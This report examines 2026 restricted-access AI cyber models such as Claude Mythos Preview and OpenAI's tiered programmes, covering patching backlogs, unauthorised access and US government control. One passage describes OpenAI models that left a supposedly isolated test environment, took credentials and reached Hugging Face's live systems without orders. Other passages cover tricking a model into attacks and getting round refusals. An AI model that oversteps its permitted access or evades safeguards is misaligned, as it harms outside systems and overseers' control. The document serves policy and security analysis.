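# Concentrated Stocks of AI Cyber Weapons: The Threat to Public Security and the Arms-Control Record

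## What a stock of AI cyber weapons is and how it could endanger the public

An AI cyber weapon is an AI model, or something produced with one, that can break into or disrupt computer systems. During 2026 a few American companies built models that search software for flaws and turn those flaws into working attacks, with little human help and better than most defenders can. The companies let only chosen and vetted users work with these abilities, a practice called restricted access. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview in April only to selected organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced at the start of September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities.

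A holder is a company, agency or other body with exclusive or nearly exclusive access to such a capability. Its stock is everything it could attack with. An outsider is anyone whom the holder could attack with the stock but who cannot use it for defence. In 2026, most hospitals, town councils, small firms and foreign governments were outsiders. Whether the stocks endanger outsiders depends partly on how computer attacks work.

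### Flaws, attacks and repairs

Suppose a company sells a program that lets water utility staff operate pumps from home. The program should reject wrong passwords, but because of a programmer's mistake, it skips the password check when the user name is longer than 500 characters. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. According to *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates software repairs, the consequences of such flaws range from exposure of someone's private data to physical damage and bodily injury.

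An attacker who notices the mistake can write a short script that sends an overlong name, enters the system and stops the pumps. The script is an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows of it, because the defenders have had no days to prepare. The entry *zero day attack* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, likewise defines the attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

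The remedy is a patch, a corrected version of the program. Someone first has to tell the company about the flaw, a step called disclosure. The finder then usually keeps the details private for a time. Most vendors recommend a limit of 90 days before full publication, and seven days for critical problems, according to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*. Once the company releases the patch, each utility still has to install it. An attacker can meanwhile compare the old version with the new one and work out the flaw, so a utility that is slow to update may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

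Up to the last step, the attacker and the company's own security staff do the same work. Both read the code and try strange inputs until something breaks. The defender will often write an exploit too, since a working break-in is the best proof that a flaw is real. A model that does this well is therefore dual-use, meaning useful both for defence and for attack. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, described such models in defenders' hands as "friendly attackers". (Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.)

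Once a flaw is found, it may be enough on its own for the attacker, while the defender must get a patch onto every affected machine. Drawing on the scholar Rebecca Slayton, *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that attack does not always win, because the balance depends on what it costs each organisation to build and run its capability. On this argument, a rich defender may gain from AI while a poor one falls further behind.

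Someone who finds a software vulnerability is not forced to disclose it. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *The Ethics of Stockpiling Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* gives an invented example. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, finds a zero-day in the software that controls an adversary's nuclear weapons facility, and the same software runs almost every electric car in the United States. If the NSA tells the software company, it loses a means of sabotage, but if it keeps quiet, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against American drivers. Most real software is used both at home and abroad, so a government that stockpiles vulnerabilities usually leaves some of its own citizens exposed.

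### Four kinds of stock

A holder can store four different things, and they lose their value in different ways.

The most important part of the stock is the model itself. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights may reveal it. The thief could then run the model without its safeguards, the filters and training that make it refuse dangerous requests. The weights of a leading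 model take up terabytes, which makes their transfer easier to notice.

Weights lose their value as a weapon when rivals train models that are just as good. Meserole told the subcommittee that the newest models' abilities followed a trend that researchers had been able to forecast. In early 2025 one team predicted that the best score on a demanding programming test would reach 87 per cent a year later, and the leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80. Rivals on the same trend should reach the same level before long. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run without the developer's control, follow some way behind. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded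 six or seven times. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what someone holding the weights could do, not what a paying customer could.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Meserole warned that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Just Security described campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers, but cautioned that it is hard for outsiders to measure how much any campaign gained.

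A page of text may completely describe an unpatched vulnerability. A thief can copy the page without removing it, so the holder may never learn of the theft. Patching a machine makes the vulnerability useless against it. The holder cannot prevent patches indefinitely, because someone else may find the same flaw independently, which specialists call rediscovery.

Finished exploits are also easy to copy, and a person who obtains one can often use it without understanding it. An exploit can remain useful for years after a patch is released, because it still works on machines that have not been updated. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen by August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. However, an attacker who uses an exploit on a closely watched network may give the victim a copy to study and block.

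The fourth kind is unpublished ways of breaking encryption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) set out attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

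Users can't simply patch a weakness in the mathematics. They must replace the method, in this case with post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and organisations with less money and less warning may well take longer. Replacement also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded, if the weakness is in the method that kept them secret. A thief might not need to take a file to steal a mathematical shortcut of this kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of the know-how behind AI systems, and a mathematical shortcut could presumably be passed on just as easily.

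The model weights matter most because a holder can use them to replace the rest of the stock. If every flaw on the list were patched, the holder could use the model to find new ones. A thief who stole the weights could do the same, while a stolen list would lose value as its flaws were patched.

### The argument that outsiders are in danger

The worry about these stocks comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

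1. A few companies and government bodies hold a strong offensive capability.
2. Outsiders can neither match that capability nor defend themselves against it.
3. Nothing reliable restrains the holders.
4. Therefore outsiders are in danger.

Versions of this concern appeared soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 essay, attributes the problem to a handful of private actors deciding, without agreed rules, who may use the technology and who may prepare against it. *How scary is Claude Mythos* expresses deep discomfort with any company or government having unrestricted access, including ones the author might like. *The coup that arrived early* summarises earlier research on how small groups might use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. That research identifies exclusive access to superhuman cyber-attack abilities as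 one of three dangers.

The conclusion is that the public would be exposed to an attack, not that one will happen. All three premises could be true of a holder with the means to attack but no motive. The second premise also joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. Someone without the bomb can do little against it, but a water utility without its own AI model can still install a patch. The harder problem is organisations that cannot manage even that. Meserole singles out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may once have ignored as not worth the effort but which automation now lets them attack with little effort.

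For exposure to become harm, something has to connect the stock to a victim, and there are five routes by which that could happen.

The most obvious danger is an attack by whoever holds the stock. Company leaders, a group of employees or a government agency could use it against competitors, political opponents or another country. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* emphasizes that when a model does more of the work, a plot needs fewer people, which leaves fewer who might refuse.

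A state could also take control of the holder. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. Ordering a company to withhold a model is very different from ordering it to attack with one, but the episode showed how quickly a government can override a company's decisions about access. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can use safety reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease them.

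Theft or a leak could endanger the public even if the holder of the weapons means no harm. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had gained access to the restricted Mythos model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaked information. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The reports indicate only that the group gained use of the model, not that it copied the weights. A state intelligence service would be harder to stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter, judges that the leading companies' defences are built to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not nation-states, though this is one writer's assessment and not the result of an inspection.

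A model could also act against its developer's wishes. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. No one at OpenAI had ordered this. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the headline that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models pursued the task they had, and that the failure belonged to the people who removed safeguards without securing the test environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner.

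In the last route, outsiders are harmed because nobody gave them the means to find and repair the flaws in their systems in time. The eventual attacker may be an ordinary criminal with no link to the holder. Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. The Stimson Center notes that Mythos does not solve the problem of patching what it finds, and that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) makes the broader point that existing systems were designed for a human pace of thought.

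### The case for restricted access

Defenders of restricted access can grant that the holders are powerful and still argue that wide access would be worse, because it would give the same capability to criminals and hostile states, who have motives that the present holders mostly lack. These groups already use weaker tools. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state tricked one of the company's coding models into attacking about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Meserole lists operations linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, as well as unskilled criminals who sell AI-written ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays. A release also cannot be undone, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once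 the developer has published them.

On this view, a short head start protects outsiders as well as holders, because a few companies maintain the operating systems, browsers and databases that nearly everyone uses, and they could find and patch the flaws before attackers have an equivalent model. This has happened on a small scale. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very common database engine, that only attackers knew about, and the flaw was fixed before they could use it.

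Exclusivity therefore exposes outsiders to a few holders but protects them from many other attackers. Much depends on the exclusivity period, the time between one holder getting a capability and others getting an equivalent. In June 2026, the Stimson Center cited an estimate that open models trail the leaders by six to nine months. That is long enough to patch a browser but probably too short to modernise a rural water utility. Critics and defenders are closer on this point than their titles suggest. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls it sensible. They disagree about who should decide and what should happen when the head start ends.

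### Older monopolies as evidence

Other dangerous capabilities were also held by only a few actors at first, and their histories can be used to test the premises one at a time. The nuclear comparison is the most contested. CEPA's *The myths of Mythos* calls it "sloppy thinking" to equate AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that no AI product creates an existential risk. That is a serious objection to comparing their destructive power, but it doesn't rule out a narrower comparison. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its conduct in those years is evidence about what does or does not restrain a sole holder.

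Cryptography is a test case for whether outsiders stay behind. The US government once treated strong encryption as a munition, but Woodward and Rogoyski recount that its export controls had largely collapsed by 2000 as the knowledge spread through academic publication and free software. The NSA's stored exploits are a test case for whether a capable agency can keep its stock from leaking, and commercial spyware is one for whether export rules and contracts bind companies that sell intrusion tools to governments. Only half of the second premise holds for smallpox virus, which officially survives in one American and one Russian laboratory, because outsiders have no virus of their own but do have a vaccine.

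## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not specifically trained to attack software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements made it better at repairing software.

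One of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview was that the model could build exploits as well as find flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). The company also lacked filters that could reliably block attackers without blocking defenders who make similar requests. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's plan to give the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix that software before other developers built comparable models.

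### What Anthropic's tests found

Most of the early evidence comes from the developer. For the main tests, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it run unattended. They then used another copy of the model to check whether each reported flaw was real and serious. The researchers looked for unknown flaws because the model might have reproduced published ones from its training data.

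Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was 16 years old. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. A flaw's age is a better sign of how hard it was to find than of how much harm it could do. The researchers did not think the FFmpeg flaw was critical and expected that an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

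The Firefox test measured how well a model builds exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages, and the browser's developers had since patched them all. In several hundred attempts to turn these flaws into exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded 29 more times. These exploits worked against the JavaScript component running by itself. An attacker targeting someone using the whole browser would also have to defeat its other defences, so the test is better evidence of the difference between the two models than of how easily either could break into Firefox.

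A broader test on about a thousand open-source projects gave a similar result. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause from one to five, where five means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 never got above grade three, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote, but it is directly relevant to the threat from outsiders, because a shortage of skilled people has always limited the number of capable attackers.

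The public could check little of this at first. By April 7 software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic could not describe the others without helping attackers. The researchers instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. A fingerprint does not reveal the report, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can confirm that the company has not altered it since publishing the fingerprint. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model to 89 per cent of them.

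### Who received the model, and on what terms

Anthropic chose the partners. The launch group had eleven other members, including Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds competing models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems and open-source code, but they ran it on Anthropic's servers or those of a large cloud company and did not receive its weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations.

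Partners that found flaws in their own products could simply fix them. Open-source software needed a longer procedure, because Anthropic was searching code that belonged to other people:

1. The model reports a possible flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. If a maintainer asks for unchecked findings, Anthropic sends them directly.
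3. The maintainer normally has 90 days to release a patch.
4. If a patch appears sooner, Anthropic waits about 45 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

On June 2 Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the new fields. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small water utility would probably never meet that test, but it would benefit if its software supplier did. In October Anthropic moved the members into one tier of a larger programme that security professionals can apply to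 join.

Anthropic made the rules itself. It consulted US officials, set its own disclosure deadlines and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects of this kind, but in October Anthropic still decided who got access. The US export directive of June was the only outside intervention that changed its plans.

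### How much the partners and maintainers repaired

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) gives some of the results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic chose these examples and has not published a total for the partners' repairs, but the results suggest that organisations with paid security teams made good use of the head start.

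Patching went much worse in open-source software. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the public count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

In May the company could reasonably answer that most reports were recent and the 90 days had not run out, but that does not explain the November figure. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, that first batch would still have had 967 flaws with no known patch more than five months later. The true number is probably higher, since some of the patches must have gone to later reports. But some reports were false alarms, maintainers judged some real flaws not worth fixing, and Anthropic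 admits that it probably misses patches released without an announcement.

Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and they were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

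The delay also left Anthropic with a stock of the older kind, a list of flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and Anthropic had passed 1,862 of them to maintainers by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 duplicated earlier reports, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws were still unreported for lack of capacity. Its models had suggested 37,966 possible flaws in all, most of which no outside firm had reviewed. A thief who copied that list would have had months to use it. Anthropic did not intend to hoard zero-days, and it slowed its reports partly to spare exhausted volunteers, but users of the affected programs were still exposed.

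### The unauthorised access

A handful of people outside the programme gained access to the model on the day Anthropic introduced it, according to a Guardian report cited in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that gathers information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web reports that they showed Bloomberg their access through screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg published the story on April 21, and Fortune reported that they still had access then. So people Anthropic had never vetted could use, for two weeks, a model the company considered too dangerous to sell.

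Anthropic replied that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the outside vendor the group had entered through. The press accounts name no victim, but that is only modest reassurance that restricting access in this way works. These users were enthusiasts who wanted to try the model and then told a reporter about it. A criminal gang or an intelligence service that got in through a contractor would have kept quiet. Each new partner also brings its own staff and suppliers, and the June expansion roughly quadrupled the number of partners, so the security requirements for new partners matter as much as which partners are chosen.

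### OpenAI's vetted access and the Astra decision

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by selling its models widely but restricting what they would do for most customers. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted security professionals a model that refuses fewer of their requests. The programme grew to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

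OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, in place from May. Ordinary customers used GPT-5.5 with the standard filters. Vetted defenders had looser filters and could use the model to study malicious programs or check that a patch worked, though OpenAI still blocked attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group received GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as staged break-ins that the network's owner has authorised. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

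In August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels under the names Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approved users prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared the levels on a set of requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model behind Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. Yet the two models were fairly close in ability, and on some tests the ordinary one did better. The ordinary model's refusals are therefore the public's main protection, and an attacker who found a reliable way around them would get most of the capability.

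On September 1 OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 3 it released Astra broadly, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced, but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. Anthropic had made a similar judgement about Claude Mythos Preview in April and withheld the whole model.

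OpenAI justifies the release by pointing to its safeguards. In tests with cyber requests written to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also runs separate filters and monitors accounts, which may still stop a request that gets past the model. But an attacker can try many times, and OpenAI was testing these defences itself, with outside testers it invited.

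Anthropic was moving in the same direction. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* reported that in June the company promised Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. In September, after customers complained that its newer models refused too much, it loosened the safeguards. Axios reported that some users could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions in cybersecurity work. It also noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure investors and governments at the same time.

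### How long the exclusivity lasted

Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival, OpenAI, was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 around April 23, about sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then compared the two. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap of less than three points is too small to put either model ahead.

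GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a full simulated attack on a company network, The Decoder reports. No one was defending the network, so the result does not show how either model would do against an alert security team. Importantly for Glasswing, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale.

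The sixteen days are the time between the two public announcements. Several partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before April 7, and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before selling it, so the real gap between the two companies could have been longer or shorter. Either way, secrecy about one model could not have kept the capability scarce for long. AISI, like Anthropic's researchers, sees these skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which every leading developer is pursuing. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models substantially exceeded that trend.

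The lead over open-weight models was longer. In July 2026 the institute found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at six to seven months. Its *Open-weight models* names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model on its cyber index. A lag of six to seven months, counted from April 7, would end between early October and early November 2026.

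The open models' results that autumn fit the estimate. On October 29 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In June Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The two tests used different flaws, so their results can't be used to rank the models, but they show a freely downloadable model doing this kind of work less than five months after the restricted one.

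After the rival company's arrival in April, a hospital had to trust two companies instead of one, and both had filters and could close an attacker's account. By the end of October, an attacker could download an open model that no company could switch off. In its June announcement, Anthropic had forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

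### Defenders who were left out

Policy researchers had a name for this approach before Mythos appeared. They call it differential access, which means arranging who can use a powerful cyber model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The developer first judges how dangerous the model is, then decides which defenders it most wants to help and whether they can use the model safely. It can then choose among three policies:

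| Policy | Who gets the capability | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, or as many defenders as possible, sometimes with subsidies | Low-risk models, or abilities already available in open models |
| Manage access | Vetted users, with identity checks and monitoring | Medium-risk and some high-risk models |
| Deny by default | A few selected defenders under strict controls | The most dangerous models |

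Glasswing began close to the strictest policy and grew looser as Anthropic added partners. OpenAI's programme was managed access from the beginning.

The strictest policy is hardest on the defenders it excludes, because they have nothing equivalent while attackers may still get something similar from an open-weight model, by theft or through a state's own research. Permission alone also does little for the weakest organisations. A school or small hospital that already struggles with ransomware rarely has staff who could run an AI security tool and act on what it finds. The holder could instead test their systems with its model and give them the results, though someone would still have to make the repairs.

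Both companies have tried to reach such organisations. Glasswing relies mainly on suppliers, whose repairs pass down to their customers. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, giving priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot that pairs access with hands-on help, run with an American centre that supports local public bodies. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use. At the time of the September announcement, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and Glasswing had about 200 partners. In June Anthropic had estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably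 need the most advanced tools. On those figures, the two programmes had reached roughly one in a hundred of those who would need them.

### Was the restriction justified?

Some critics doubt that there was much to restrict. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, posted on June 8, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and that this had become common wisdom because the press uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data looked fishy, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust.

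The complaint about finding flaws has some support. Anthropic concedes that many models on general sale already find large numbers of flaws, and its customers were patching thousands with one of them. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, had performed on par with Mythos Preview in the British tests. This weakens the larger claim that Glasswing gave partners a search tool that nobody else could offer. The evidence of a jump is better for building exploits. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Anthropic's earlier model twice, though Anthropic ran the test itself and compared no other company's models. The result fits Anthropic's account, since its researchers gave exploit-building as a main reason for the limited release.

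About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found an even lower repair rate. Of the 26,153 findings it counted, 202, or 0.8 per cent, had been fixed. The total includes thousands of suggestions that no human had checked, so the rate is a poor measure of how maintainers respond to a proper report, but a fair measure of how much of the model's output had led to a repair. The fingerprints partly answer the complaint about trust, because they commit Anthropic to particular findings in advance. They do not show whether the company chose its partners well or prevented unauthorised access.

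Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, also object that access rules for a single model target the wrong thing, because what an attacker can do depends on both the model and the software around it. That software feeds the model tasks, gives it tools and checks its results. The paper cites a test of command-line work in which the same model passed between about 20 and 80 per cent of the tasks, depending on the software. If a weaker, freely available model with good software around it can do much of what a restricted model does, withholding the stronger model reduces the danger less than its test scores suggest.

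They propose that whoever controls a system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess it. Often that is the person who assembled the system, not the company that trained the model, and EU law has no clear category for such a person. Glasswing is an example of how this knowledge spreads. In May Anthropic began giving qualifying customers' security teams the tools developed for work with Mythos Preview, to help them get more out of its public models. The customers' purpose was defensive, but the tools could also help an attacker if they leaked.

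Riegler and colleagues still call restriction necessary, though not sufficient. The best defence of Anthropic's decision is similar, and it is that the decision gave repairs a head start. This holds even if Mythos is not unique, because even a modest advantage is worth denying to attackers while repairs are under way. By Anthropic's own admission, its filters were also not ready for a public release in April.

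Those months helped some defenders more than others. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could fix their own code almost as fast as the model found flaws in it, and their customers are probably safer as a result. Open-source maintainers produced 629 known patches for 5,087 reported flaws in the same seven months, and by then an open-weight model could build exploits cheaply. Paying more maintainers to check and repair code would have reduced the backlog faster than a longer embargo on the model. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security, 4 per cent of the value of the free Mythos use it offered.

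## US government control over access to the models, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, US officials had barred every foreigner from two newer Anthropic models for more than two weeks, and they were approving the first customers for an OpenAI model one by one. The shift began with a dispute over whether a company could forbid the government from using its product in certain ways.

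### The dispute over military and surveillance uses

The Defense Department was already a large customer. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) on classified government networks. Military and intelligence staff reportedly used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies won contracts worth up to $200 million each.

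In negotiations in February 2026, the department wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use", according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It did not want its models to run fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable, an objection that better models could remove. It also did not want them used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

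On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". Anthropic sued. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. An appeals court upheld another, which still lets the department remove the company's products from its systems. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on classified systems.

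A company might limit a government's misuse of a model by refusing to allow it. Anthropic kept to its refusal, and a court shielded it from part of the punishment, but about nine weeks later the department had eight other suppliers. One supplier's refusal probably can't restrain a state for long when other companies are willing to sell.

The White House also reportedly opposed a plan by Anthropic to admit about 70 more organisations to Mythos Preview. Anthropic still expanded Project Glasswing on June 2, the same day Trump signed an executive order that gave officials a formal role in companies' choice of users.

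### The executive order of June 2

Trump had nearly signed an almost identical draft of the order two weeks earlier, in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting top AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The main change was how long officials would have with a new model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

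Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other agencies, which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to select those partners.

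Under this procedure, the government gets access to a model before both the chosen defenders and the public. If Anthropic had followed it with Mythos Preview, Apple and Microsoft might have received the model a month after federal testers did. OpenAI announced a comparable model sixteen days after Mythos, so a full review could use up much of the defenders' head start. The delay would matter less if officials tested the model while the company was still finishing it.

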